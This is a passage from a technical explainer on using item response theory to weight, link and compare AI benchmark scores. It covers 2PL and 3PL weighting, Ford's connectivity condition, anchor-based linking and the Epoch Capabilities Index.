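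At an ability of 0.29, N should solve about 27 of the shallow items, but it solved 35. The 2PL model gives those eight extra correct answers little weight because success on shallow items is only weakly related to ability. This weighting makes sense if N was lucky, but it hides a real strength if the shallow items test a separate skill that N has and M lacks.

Takayama and Shimizu (2026) show the effect of weighting on real models in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*. They fitted a 2PL model to questions about government and politics from the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, using the probability that each AI model assigned to the correct option. When they plotted ability against the average probability, the AI models fell into several curved bands, one of them made up mostly of models derived from Mistral. When they weighted each question by its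 slope in the average, two of the bands nearly merged. They note that this follows from the estimating equation, so it doesn't show that the differences between model families are unimportant.

A 2PL model weights each correct answer by the question's slope, not its difficulty. In a conference talk written up by AI Engineer (2026), the speaker compared Claude Opus 4.1, which answered 245 of 337 questions correctly, with Gemini 3 Pro, which answered 247 of the same questions correctly. Gemini's fitted ability was almost one standard deviation higher. The speaker attributed the gap to the difference between answering harder and easier questions correctly. In a 2PL fit, though, answering harder questions correctly gives a model a higher ability than another model with the same total only if those questions also have steeper slopes.

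### Allowing for guesses

A model that knows nothing will still get about a quarter of four-option questions right. The three-parameter, or 3PL, model adds a guessing floor, c:

p = c + (1 − c) σ(a(θ − b))

With c = 0.25, a model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has an expected score of 62.5% instead of 50%.

Ignoring the floor can distort a comparison between tests. For example, Y's harder items might be four-option questions while X's easier items require written answers. Removing the floor from Y's 60% leaves (0.60 − 0.25)/0.75 = 47%, which lowers Y's estimated ability from 1.41 to 0.87 and its lead over X from 1.0 logit to 0.5.

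We learn very little about a model's ability from a score near the guessing rate. On 100 four-option items, a score of 30% has a 95% confidence interval from about 21% to 39%. That range includes the 25% expected from guessing, so the model could have guessed every answer.

The floor also changes how much each correct answer counts. If s is σ(a(θ − b)), which we can read as the chance that the model can solve the item without guessing, the item's weight is its slope multiplied by s/p, the chance that a correct answer was not a guess. On a four-option question, s/p is 0.97 for a model with a 90% chance of solving it without guessing, and 0.31 for a model with a 10% chance. So if two models have the same number of correct answers and the items have equal slopes, the 3PL model gives a higher ability estimate to the one that solved easier items, because correct answers to hard questions are more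 likely to be guesses.

### Accuracy or ability?

When a weighted ability estimate and average accuracy rank the same models differently, evaluators need to decide which to use. Jo and Wilson (2026) object in *Position* that evaluators often make this choice without saying so. Average accuracy treats capability as expected performance on a particular set of questions, all counted equally. An item response model treats capability as an unobserved trait that produces the answers according to an assumed equation. Jo and Wilson call these two different theories of capability and argue that the results are not directly comparable.

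Jo and Wilson tested seven small open models on eight tasks, with several phrasings of each question. Accuracy and the item response model mostly ranked the models in the same order, but the item response model separated some that accuracy could not, and did so with fewer questions. One Qwen model had the same accuracy on two tasks but a lower estimated ability on the task with easier questions. Accuracy and ability differ here because the ability estimate corrects for difficulty across different questions, as with X and Y. This correction is easier to defend than reranking models that took the same test, provided that the difficulties really are on one scale.

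The case for weighting benchmark questions is that they vary in quality, but plain accuracy counts them all equally. Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) argue in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* that items that separate models well deserve more weight, and that items whose answers leaked into training data deserve less. Wrong answer keys and ambiguous wording can also weaken the link between ability and success. Stanford AIMS Lab describes a check of nine benchmarks for items whose results didn't correlate with results on the rest of the test. On the benchmark where the check performed best, human experts confirmed that 42 of the 50 most suspicious items were invalid.

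But a good item can also have a shallow slope. Takayama and Shimizu fitted slopes separately for each MMLU subject, using more than 6,500 model entries. In high school mathematics, 121 of the 270 questions had a slope of zero, so they had no influence on the models' estimated abilities. The remaining questions had a median difficulty 2.3 standard deviations above the average ability of the main group of models. Many of the zero slopes probably arose because most of the models could only guess. The same questions might separate stronger models very well, so weights estimated from one pool of models may not suit the next generation.

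Qu and colleagues compared 2PL and accuracy rankings across seven benchmarks and found that they agreed less on benchmarks with more uneven slopes. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-72B ranked substantially higher by ability than by accuracy, which they take as a sign that accuracy may underestimate these models. The disagreement alone doesn't show this, since uneven weights will produce different rankings whether or not the weights are better. It would be stronger evidence if the weighted ranking predicted the models' results on new questions better than the accuracy ranking did.

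The weighting also makes ability harder to interpret. In the Rasch model, a lead of one logit multiplies the odds of success by 2.7 on every item. In the 2PL model, a lead of one unit multiplies them by 7.4 on an item with a slope of 2 and by 1.6 on an item with a slope of 0.5. The AI models still rank in the same order on every item, but an ability gap no longer converts to a fixed odds ratio or number of Elo points. Stanford AIMS Lab explains that some researchers prefer to drop items that don't fit the Rasch model so that ability keeps a common unit. Others reply that this discards information about which items are useful.

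Stanford AIMS Lab argues that reporting an average score is justified only if the number of correct answers contains all the information the results provide about ability, as it does in the Rasch model. That is too strict if the average is only meant to describe performance on the test's questions. A company whose customers ask similar questions in similar proportions can use accuracy without any theory of ability. It needs an item response model, or something like one, to compare models that took different tests or to predict performance on harder questions. Jo and Wilson similarly don't consider any theory strictly better. They recommend that evaluators state what a higher score is supposed to mean and check whether their conclusions hold under other reasonable theories.

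### How many models does the fit need?

School tests typically give a limited number of questions to many students, while AI benchmarks often do the reverse. For example, *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) fitted an item response model to 41,871 items using only 12 AI models. Having many items helps to estimate the models' abilities, but the precision of each item's estimated difficulty and slope depends on how many models attempted it.

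In the Rasch model, if n models each attempt an item once, the standard error of the item's estimated difficulty is at least 2/√n logits. The error reaches this minimum only when every model has a 50% chance of solving the item.

| Models | Smallest standard error of an item's difficulty, in logits | In Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.58 | 100 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 35 |
| 192 | 0.14 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 11 |

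The row for 192 models matches the number that Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) used in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. They describe their work on eight benchmarks as the largest analysis of this kind for language model safety tests. In simulations with 25 to 1,000 models, Takayama and Shimizu found that errors in both slopes and difficulties fell in proportion to 1/√n with n models, once n was at least 100. In that range, halving the error takes four times as many models.

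Running the same models repeatedly is a partial substitute for testing more models. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* ran each of its 12 models up to 32 times per item, which would cut the smallest standard error from 0.58 to 0.10 logits if the models followed the Rasch equation exactly. But if a model is unusually good at a particular item, repetition won't average that out, because the advantage recurs in every run. The paper's difficulty estimates were stable when it left out one model at a time, so no single model determined the results, but a different set of 12 could still give different ones.

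Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested how well the fitting methods cope with AI data. They took item parameters and distributions of model ability from six widely used language model benchmarks and used them to simulate tables of right and wrong answers under three common item response models. Because they had chosen the true values, they could see how far each estimate was off. They ran 18,000 simulation conditions and compared four methods:

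- Marginal maximum likelihood assumes a distribution for the models' abilities, usually a bell curve, and averages over it when estimating the items.
- Markov chain Monte Carlo draws thousands of plausible sets of abilities and item parameters, which is thorough but slow.
- Variational inference replaces that slow sampling with a simpler approximation.
- The pseudo-Siamese estimator, the method that Zhou and colleagues used, trains one neural network for the AI models and another for the items.

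Jiang and colleagues judged the methods on whether they could run and how well they recovered the models' rankings, their predicted performance and the items' characteristics. The classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The methods built for larger datasets could run, but their model rankings and item estimates could be unreliable when there were few models or abilities didn't follow a bell curve. AI models' abilities are often skewed or clustered, for instance when a pool contains many small open models and a few frontier ones. The simulated answers followed an item response model exactly, so the methods could make further errors on real AI models' answers, which may not fit one.

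Slopes can be hard to estimate when models fall into clusters of similar ability. Suppose that ten weak models have an ability of −2 and ten strong ones have an ability of +2. For an item with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, there is about an 8% chance that every strong model solves it and every weak one fails. The fit then keeps improving as the estimated slope increases, so maximum likelihood gives the item an infinite slope, and its difficulty could be almost anywhere between the two groups. On a benchmark with 1,000 such items, about 80 would have this problem, and they would dominate the weighted scores unless the slopes were limited. Adding a few models with abilities near 0 would make this problem much less common.

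Qu and colleagues had similar difficulties with real data, even with results for 2,211 models on six benchmarks. A standard program for marginal maximum likelihood, mirt, failed to converge on the four largest benchmarks, which had between 1,192 and 12,032 items. The researchers attribute such failures to problems such as items that nearly all models answer the same way. In their simulations, py-irt, a program based on variational inference, was much less accurate than the alternatives. Their own method ran at least 41 times faster than the quickest rival on all six benchmarks, which suggests that the computing problem is solvable, although faster software doesn't help when there are too few models.

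Errors in the item estimates matter more in some uses than in others. If all models took the same items, a Rasch fit ranks them by accuracy even if its difficulty estimates are poor. If they took different items, errors in individual difficulties partly cancel out over a long test, but an error that makes one whole test look too easy does not. In a 2PL fit, errors can change the ranking even when all models took the same items, because the estimated slopes determine how much each answer counts. With only 12 models, each model provides a twelfth of the data used to estimate the weights in its own score.

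## What links results from different test sets to one scale

Model X took only easier items and Model Y took only harder ones, so comparing them required knowing that Y's items were two logits harder. Analysts can estimate that difference only from other models or items that connect the two tests, not from X's and Y's own results. They call this linking, and they call the shared models or items anchors.

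### What the results leave undetermined

The Bradley-Terry and Rasch models use only differences, so the whole scale can shift up or down without changing the predictions, and someone has to choose a zero. *Maximum likelihood estimation in the sparse Rasch model* (Peng, Qu and colleagues, 2025) sets either one ability or the sum of all abilities and difficulties to zero.

When each item or benchmark has its own slope, the scale's unit is arbitrary, as well as its zero point. Doubling every ability and difficulty and halving every slope leaves a(θ − b) unchanged. Ho and colleagues fixed both the zero point and the unit by setting the difficulty of one benchmark, the commonsense reasoning test WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method and rescales the result.

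The choice of zero never changes the gap between two models, but it does change the error bars. Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022), in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, proved that making the abilities sum to zero gives the smallest total variance. They also showed that a poorly chosen reference can spread uncertainty to all the other competitors. In the earlier four-model example, where A played B, B played C and D played C, the standard errors in Elo points are:

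| Model | C's rating fixed | D's rating fixed | Average rating fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 57 | 71 | 38 |
| B | 40 | 59 | 25 |
| C | 0 | 43 | 25 |
| D | 43 | 0 | 40 |

The gap between A and D has a standard error of 71 points in all three columns. Readers can't calculate this standard error from the separate error bars on the two ratings, because the errors are correlated.

Suppose that one group of models took benchmark E, another group took benchmark H, and the two benchmarks share no models or items. An analyst can add 5 to every ability and difficulty on the H side without changing any predicted result. The same data therefore fit equally well whether every H model is stronger than every E model or weaker. Testing the same models on more items from their own benchmark wouldn't help. If the item response model also estimates a slope for each item, the analyst can rescale the abilities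 and difficulties on each side separately as well.

A program may still rank two groups of models together when no matches link them. In an arena, for example, a penalty on the squared abilities gives each group an average ability of zero. This amounts to assuming that the groups are equally strong on average, which is a bad assumption if one group's models are a year newer.

### Ford's condition

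Even when two groups have competed against each other, their results may not determine the gap between them. In 1957, Lester Ford Jr. showed that a Bradley-Terry fit has a single finite answer, once the scale's zero point is chosen, exactly when every possible division of the competitors into two groups meets one condition: at least one member of each group has beaten a member of the other. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) credits the proof to both Zermelo and Ford.

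The condition can fail in two ways. If the groups never met, any gap between their scores fits equally well. If they met and one side won every contest, the best-fitting gap is infinite. The symptom, which Butler and Whelan describe in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, is that some estimated win probabilities equal 0 or 1. Wu and colleagues think it more reasonable to analyse such groups separately.

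We can check Ford's condition by drawing an arrow from the winner to the loser of every contest. The condition holds if we can get from any competitor to any other by following the arrows, in which case the graph is called strongly connected. Chen, Hartline and Zoeter (2023) apply this to tests in *Fair Grading Algorithms for Randomized Exams*, drawing an arrow from the student to the question for a right answer and the reverse for a wrong one. They prove that a unique estimate exists within each strongly connected part of the graph.

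In one example from Chen and colleagues, a student got one question right and one wrong, so a simple average predicts a 50% chance that the student will solve a third. But everyone who attempted the third question solved it, including two students who had failed the question this student got right. Because nobody failed the third question, no arrow leads out of it and it has no finite difficulty. Chen and colleagues therefore predict that the student would certainly solve it. So few answers don't justify certainty, but they do suggest that the third question is easy.

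For AI benchmarks, Ford's condition means that a link model needs both right and wrong answers on each benchmark. Suppose only one model has taken both E and H. If it solves every item on E, arrows lead from it to E's items but none lead back, so E could be any distance below H. If it fails every item on H, H could be any distance above E. Both cases are likely when an old benchmark has become too easy and its replacement is very hard. A single wrong answer satisfies the condition, but the link is still imprecise because lopsided results carry little information.

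When items are assigned at random, a large table needs only a few answers per test-taker to stay connected. By the theory that Peng and colleagues use, a table of 1,000 test-takers and 1,000 items is likely to split if each test-taker answers fewer than about seven items. They prove that above a constant multiple of that threshold, the estimates exist and become accurate as the table grows. Tables of AI scores are much fuller, but their gaps aren't random. Older models mostly have scores on older benchmarks and newer models on newer ones, so a table can be a quarter full and still have only a few models connecting its older and newer halves.

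### A simulation with too few pairings

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) simulated how missing pairings affect an arena's rankings. They gave seven models true ratings from 1,000 to 1,450, generated 2,000 contests in each of two scenarios, and fitted ratings with Chatbot Arena's own code. When every pair could meet, the fit ranked all seven models correctly. When each model could meet only some of the others, the fit misplaced the four weakest, whose true ratings were 1,200, 1,150, 1,101 and 1,000.

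The number of contests was the same, so the difference came from the pairings. If 2,000 contests are spread evenly over all 21 pairs of seven similar models, the gap between any two models has a standard error of about 20 Elo points. If the same number of contests forms a chain of six pairings, the variance formula for a chain gives a standard error of about 20 points between neighbours and 47 points between the models at the two ends.

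Sparsity and disconnection are different problems, although Singh and colleagues describe their second scenario as both. More contests of any kind will reduce the error in a sparse arena that still meets Ford's condition, but only contests between the separate groups can help in a disconnected one. Retiring old models can make an arena sparse and, in extreme cases, disconnect it.

### Linking through a shared model

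An AI model's scores on two benchmarks give a direct estimate of the difference in the benchmarks' difficulty. In the Rasch model, subtracting the AI model's logit on one benchmark from its logit on the other cancels its ability and leaves that difference.

Suppose the items within each benchmark are equally difficult, and link model L scores 88% on the easy benchmark and 50% on the hard one. The logits of these scores are 1.99 and 0, so the hard benchmark is about 2.0 logits harder. Now suppose some of the easy benchmark's answers leaked into L's training data and raised L's score on that benchmark to 95%. The logit of that score is 2.94, so the hard benchmark now appears to be 2.9 logits harder, although neither benchmark has changed.

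The whole error passes into every comparison across the two benchmarks. Model U took only the easy benchmark and scored 86%, while model V took only the hard one and scored 40%:

| Quantity, in logits | L scores 88% on the easy benchmark | L scores 95% on the easy benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the easy benchmark | 0 | 0 |
| Difficulty of the hard benchmark | 1.99 | 2.94 |
| Ability of U | 1.82 | 1.82 |
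| Ability of V | 1.59 | 2.54 |
| V's lead over U | −0.23 | 0.72 |

The leak reverses the order of U and V, even though neither saw the leaked answers. Every model that took only the hard benchmark gains 0.95 logits, or 165 Elo points, relative to every model that took only the easy one. Comparisons between models that took the same benchmark stay correct, so the error isn't visible within either benchmark.

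Longer tests don't solve this problem. With 1,000 items on each benchmark, the standard error of the link would be 0.12 logits, and the leak's effect is eight times as large. More link models help if their errors are independent. With ten of them, a leak to one moves the average gap by only about 0.1 logits, and the analyst can see that one model's gap differs from the other nine. But old benchmarks have had years to spread across the internet, and the models that link an old benchmark to a new one may all have trained on similar data. A leak that helps all the link models equally is a form of differential item functioning. It makes the new benchmark look harder than it is, and the models tested only on that benchmark look stronger than they are.

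### Linking through shared items

Analysts often link school tests through shared questions instead of shared students. In the standard design that Chen and colleagues describe, two groups of students take different forms of a test, and both forms contain the same block of questions. Analysts fit an item response model to each form separately, then shift and stretch one scale until its estimates for the shared questions match those on the other.

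A common way to do this is to match the mean and the standard deviation, a method called mean-sigma linking. Suppose the shared questions have an average difficulty of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1.0 on the first scale, and an average of −0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.8 on the second. Multiplying the second scale by 1.0/0.8 = 1.25 matches the spread, and adding 0.7 then matches the average:

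first scale = 1.25 × second scale + 0.7

An ability or difficulty of 1.0 on the second scale becomes 1.95, and every slope on the second scale is divided by 1.25. One shared question would be enough to find the shift if the stretch were already known, but finding both takes at least two shared questions with different difficulties.

This design needs a block of questions that everyone in both groups answers. If each student gets a different random set of questions, there is no such block, but analysts can fit one model to all the results together. Every question that two students have both answered helps to link them. Chen and colleagues simulated an exam in which 35 students each answered 10 random questions from a bank of 22. The unluckiest student's average grade was about 13% away from the correct one under simple averaging, and about 1.6% away under the joint fit. The simulation favoured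 the joint fit because the simulated answers followed the Rasch model. On answers from a real exam, the joint fit predicted better than simple averaging only when students had at least seven questions each.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, used mean-sigma linking with shared models. Their method, ATLAS, chooses items to suit each model and requires the difficulty, slope and guessing floor of every item beforehand. Fitting thousands of items at once was too slow, so they split each benchmark into subsets of at least 100 items, fitted each subset separately, and then aligned the subsets by matching the models' average ability and spread. For the commonsense test HellaSwag, 3,467 models had answered all 5,600 items, which the researchers divided into 50 subsets. They say computation grows with the cube of the number of items, so 50 equal subsets would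 cut it by a factor of 2,500.

Li and colleagues argue that AI models suit this method better than people do because, unlike students, they can answer 5,600 questions without tiring or improving with practice. With thousands of link models, a leak to a few of them would barely change the scale. But every model had taken every item, so ATLAS links subsets only to save computing time. It doesn't have to link groups of models that took different tests, which is the hard part of comparing frontier models.

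### How many shared models are enough?

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examined two links that forecasters might want to use. One joins MMLU to its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The other joins two versions of the time horizon from METR, a research organisation. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate.

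For each link, Costa plotted the new scores against the old ones and fitted a straight line. If the slope is 1, adding a constant converts old scores to new ones; otherwise, the scale has also stretched or shrunk.

Seven systems had results on both Time Horizon 1.0 and 1.1. A line relating the logarithms of their new horizons to those of their old ones had a slope of 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.021 to 1.390. Leaving out one system at a time gave slopes from 1.126 to 1.275. If one system's horizon was eight times another's on the old version, the line predicts a ratio of about 12 on the new one. A forecaster who joined the two series with a constant shift on the log scale would therefore mistake some of the change in scale for progress.

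Six systems had taken both MMLU and MMLU-Pro, and the slope depended on how Costa expressed the scores:

| How the scores are expressed | Slope from MMLU to MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|
| Logits | 0.976 |
| Probits (like logits, but based on the bell curve) | 1.043 |
| Percentages | 1.312 |
| Logarithms of the percentages | 1.984 |

Percentages and logits can disagree because percentages bunch together near 100%. Suppose a new benchmark is one logit harder than the old one. Models that scored 80% and 88% on the old benchmark would score 60% and 73% on the new one. The gap between them would grow from 8 percentage points to 13 but stay the same in logits. The MMLU results fit this pattern, which mildly supports linking in logits.

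The support is only mild because six systems are too few to rule out a substantial stretch in the scale. The confidence interval for the logit slope runs from 0.793 to 1.159, so two models that are 2 logits apart on MMLU could be 1.6 or 2.3 logits apart on MMLU-Pro. MMLU-Pro also differs from MMLU in its questions, answer options and the reasoning it requires, and the number of options affects the score expected from guessing.

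Costa calculated that both links had an 80% chance of detecting a slope that differed from 1 by about 25%. To have the same chance of detecting a 10% difference, the MMLU link would need 23 shared systems and the METR link 31, assuming the new systems were as noisy and as spread out as the old ones. Doubling the spread of the old scores improves the precision of the slope as much as quadrupling the number of systems, so Costa recommends choosing shared systems from across the old score range and from different model families.

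The calculation also treats the old scores as exact. Random errors in them would tend to pull the estimated slope towards zero, so the true stretch in the METR scale may be greater than 1.206.

### Adding new tests without changing the old scale

When a new benchmark arrives, an analyst could refit everything together. But a new joint fit changes the estimates for old items, so abilities from last year's fit are no longer on quite the same scale as this year's. Habba, Itzhak and colleagues (2026), in *Growing Pains*, instead use fixed-parameter calibration, a standard method in educational testing that keeps the estimates for old items fixed. It works in four steps:

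1. A set of reference models answers the first dataset, and the analyst fits an item response model to the results.
2. A clustering program groups items with similar characteristics, and the most typical item in each group becomes an anchor.
3. When a new dataset arrives, the analyst estimates its items' characteristics while keeping those of the existing anchors fixed. The new dataset then contributes its own anchors.
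4. A new model answers only the anchors. The analyst estimates its ability from those answers and predicts its accuracy on the full datasets.

The third step is easiest to see in the Rasch model. Suppose that 100 reference models all have an ability of 1.0 on the scale set by the fixed anchors, and that 40 of them solve a new item. The item's difficulty must then be 1.0 + ln(60/40) = 1.41. This places the item on the existing scale without changing any values already on it. Habba and colleagues use a more complex version of the 2PL model, in which each AI model has several abilities.

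They tested the method on 395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which covers six datasets, and on 428 models with results for the 57 subjects of MMLU. They added the datasets or subjects one at a time in random order, and at each step predicted the models' accuracy on the latest addition. With 100 anchors per dataset (1% of the items in HellaSwag), the predictions were off by 2 to 3 percentage points on average, and the error didn't build up as the suite grew.

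On the Open LLM Leaderboard, Habba and colleagues also compared the predicted rankings with the rankings from the full datasets:

| Method | Rank correlation with 25 questions per dataset | With 100 | With 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on random questions | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Refitting everything together | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Fixed-parameter calibration | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

Keeping the old anchors fixed is almost as accurate as refitting everything. With 100 or more questions per dataset, anchors are only slightly better than random questions, because 100 answers already give a fair estimate of a model's accuracy.

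These results are better evidence for predicting scores than for comparing models across time. Each test model answered anchors from the same dataset its score was predicted on, so the prediction didn't rely on the link alone. In practice, later datasets tend to be harder and later models stronger, and a random order doesn't reproduce this trend.

Choosing the items with the steepest slopes as anchors gave much larger errors than choosing anchors by clustering, because the steepest items covered only a narrow part of the range. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, predictions were unstable with 25 reference models and became reliable at roughly 100, but 25 were enough on MMLU.

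Holding the anchors' difficulty estimates constant also preserves any errors in them. If an anchor's answer leaks after calibration, later models will solve it more often, and its unchanged difficulty estimate will make them look more capable than they are.

### When a new model is off the scale

*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) links results through both items and models. Its method, Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, has a separate Rasch scale for each of four behaviours: refusing harmful requests, not refusing harmless ones, following instructions with constraints, and resisting pressure to agree with the user. Nine open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters answered every candidate item 40 times. The researchers kept the items that at least one model passed between 20% and 80% of the time. They fixed the difficulties of these items, 183 to 416 per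 behaviour, to use them as anchors.

An adaptive program first picks anchors for a new model to answer. These shared items place the model on the scale. If its ability falls outside the range of the nine reference models, a search program writes new items that the new model passes about half the time. The nine reference models then answer those items too, which gives the items a difficulty on the existing scale.

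Wang and colleagues used nine reference models, far fewer than the 100 or so that Habba and colleagues needed on the Open LLM Leaderboard. To test whether the scale depended on any one model, they removed each in turn and refitted the item difficulties. The removed model's ability never changed by more than 0.082 logits, or 14 Elo points. Half of the item difficulties changed by no more than about 0.1 logits, but one in twenty changed by more than 0.34 to 0.52 logits, depending on the behaviour. The typical change was 2.5 to 3.6 times as large as in simulations where the Rasch model held exactly, so the reference models differ in ways that a single ability doesn't capture.

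The scale is much less certain beyond the reference models' range. On refusing harmful requests, the nine reference models had abilities from −0.76 to 1.05. A new model, Falcon-H1R-7B, had an estimated ability of 4.91 on the adaptive test and 3.60 on the full set of anchors. After the search added 47 usable items near Falcon's level, the estimate was 3.28 (standard error 0.03) with all the anchors and 3.12 (standard error 0.05) with only those from the adaptive test. These standard errors don't include any error in the items' difficulties.

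That assumption is weakest for the new items. The strongest reference model would pass an item with a difficulty of 3.3 only about 10% of the time, and the others less often. The item's estimated difficulty therefore depends on a few successes and on the Rasch curve being accurate far from the reference models' abilities. On instruction following, where Falcon was only slightly out of range, adding new items moved its estimate from 1.38 to 1.76, a change more than ten times the reported standard error. Reference models closer to Falcon's ability would give a more reliable link, but the set of nine would then need stronger models added as the field improves.

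## Two indexes that apply the correction across benchmarks

Two organisations publish running comparisons of frontier models that depend on this kind of linking. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses each model's average score on whole benchmarks, so it can draw on almost any published score. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, uses each model's result on every task. CAISI therefore mostly has to run the tests itself, but it knows which tasks each model solved.

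### From benchmark averages to an index

Ho and colleagues, whose method became the ECI, treat a whole benchmark as if it were one item with partial credit:

score = σ(slope × (ability − difficulty))

This looks like the 2PL equation, but the slope partly reflects how much the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. Suppose half the tasks have a difficulty of −2 and half have a difficulty of +2, all with a slope of 1. A model with an ability of 0 scores 50%, and a model with an ability of 1 scores 61%. If every task had a difficulty of 0, the second model would score 73%. Near its midpoint, the mixed benchmark therefore behaves like a single item with a slope of about 0.45.

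The 2025 fit used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover about 19% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Ho and colleagues left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks because they wanted plenty of overlap. Some scores came from Epoch's own runs, which use the same setup for every model, and others came from outside sources, whose setups often differ from model to model.

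They fitted the equation by least squares, which picks the values that minimize the sum of the squared differences between actual and predicted scores. They added a small penalty to avoid extreme values. With WinoGrande's difficulty and slope fixed, they had 253 numbers left to estimate, about one for every five scores.

Least squares penalizes an error of five percentage points equally everywhere on the scale. But going from 50% to 55% is a gain of 0.2 logits, while going from 92% to 97% is a gain of 1.0. Scores near the top of a benchmark therefore have little influence on the estimated abilities, even when the models differ a lot.

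### The Bayesian version

In November 2026 Epoch replaced this fit with a Bayesian one. A Bayesian fit starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown, called a prior, and uses the data to narrow it. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says Epoch made the change to get better-justified uncertainty estimates and to compare models directly.

Epoch AI gives abilities and difficulties wide, flat priors, so the scores determine them almost entirely. The slopes share a prior whose spread is estimated from the data. This prior pulls the slope of a benchmark with few scores towards a typical value.

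The fit also needs to know how far a real score is likely to fall from the predicted one. Epoch uses a beta distribution, which covers the range between 0 and 1, with a standard deviation of:

2s√(μ(1 − μ))

Here μ is the predicted score and s is the benchmark's own noise level, which the fit estimates. If s is 0.1, the standard deviation is 10 percentage points at a predicted score of 50%, 6 points at 90% and 2 points at 99%. A five-point error near 100% now counts for much more than the same error near 50%.

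The beta distribution can't produce a score of exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch changes scores of 0% to 0.1% and scores of 100% to 99.9%. Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice of 99.9% matters. The formula for the beta distribution suggests this is because a score's effect on the estimated ability depends on its logit, which grows without limit as the score approaches 100%. On a 30-question test, 29 correct answers have a logit of 3.4. A perfect score has a logit of 6.9 if Epoch clips it to 99.9%, but only 4.6 if it clips it to 99%. One extra correct answer could therefore have a large effect, and the size of that effect depends partly on which clipping value Epoch chooses.

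The index includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, after adjustment for each benchmark's scoring range. It then uses all of that model's scores, including any near 0% or 100%.

The fit produces thousands of plausible sets of abilities, difficulties and slopes. Epoch shifts and rescales each set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, then reports each model's average score across the sets. The published range is a 90% credible interval, from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Because the two anchor models' scores are fixed, the uncertainty in the gap between them appears in the other models' scores instead. If that gap were 5% smaller than estimated and nothing else changed, a model at 174 would move to about 176.

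Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that switching to the Bayesian fit changed the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average. On November 11, 2026, the top score was 174, for Claude Fable 5.2. The previous record was 169, set by GPT-6 Astra. The new fit also gives the probability that one model is more capable than another. For Astra, this is 72% against Claude Opus 5.5 and 99% against Claude Fable 5.1. These probabilities assume that the equation is right, so they don't include the chance that a single ability describes the models badly.

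### What one ECI point means

A point is one-twentieth of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The amount a point adds to a model's score varies by benchmark. Epoch AI illustrates this with WeirdML, which tests models on unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, which tests them on abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes differ.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
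|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |
| Effect of one ECI point on the odds | × 1.08 | × 1.23 |
| Effect of 20 ECI points on the odds | × 5 | × 67 |

One ECI point therefore corresponds to about 14 Elo points on WeirdML and 36 on ARC-AGI. The index's equation also shows which benchmarks can still separate the leading models. It predicts that a model with an ECI of 169 would score 87% on WeirdML and one with an ECI of 174 would score 91%, but that both would score more than 99% on ARC-AGI. A steep benchmark distinguishes well between models near its own difficulty but hardly at all between models 25 points above it, so the leading models' ECI scores depend mainly on newer, harder benchmarks.

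### How well does the index predict?

Ho and colleagues compared predicted and actual scores using R², the share of the variation in scores that the predictions explain. The average R² was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. Claude models did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models did the reverse. Later models also specialise. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra trailed Fable 5.1 on software engineering despite leading the overall index.

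Those figures come from scores already used in the fit. As a harder test, Ho and colleagues repeatedly hid a tenth of the scores and predicted them from the rest. The predictions were typically off by about 10 percentage points. That is accurate enough to place a model in the right part of a benchmark's range, but not to tell apart two models whose scores would differ by three points.

They then compared the abilities with METR's time horizons, which the index doesn't use. They fitted a straight line between ability and the logarithm of the time horizon for about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest, which gave an R² of 0.85. Using scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, instead of the abilities gave 0.75, and the median across the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath gave 0.97, but on only about ten models.

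The comparison with time horizons is good evidence that the index captures more than a typical benchmark does. It is weaker evidence about small differences between models, because both measures rise steadily with release date and would correlate strongly even if they ranked models released in the same month differently.

### Two weaknesses of fitting whole benchmarks

Ho and colleagues think that their estimates for the newest benchmarks are too high. Few models do well on a new, hard benchmark, so most of its scores lie on the flat lower part of the curve, where difficulty and slope are hard to estimate separately. Suppose every strong model has an ability of 150 and scores 2%. The benchmark's difficulty is then about 169 if the slope is 0.2, or about 189 if the slope is 0.1. Finding out which is right requires models that score well above 2%.

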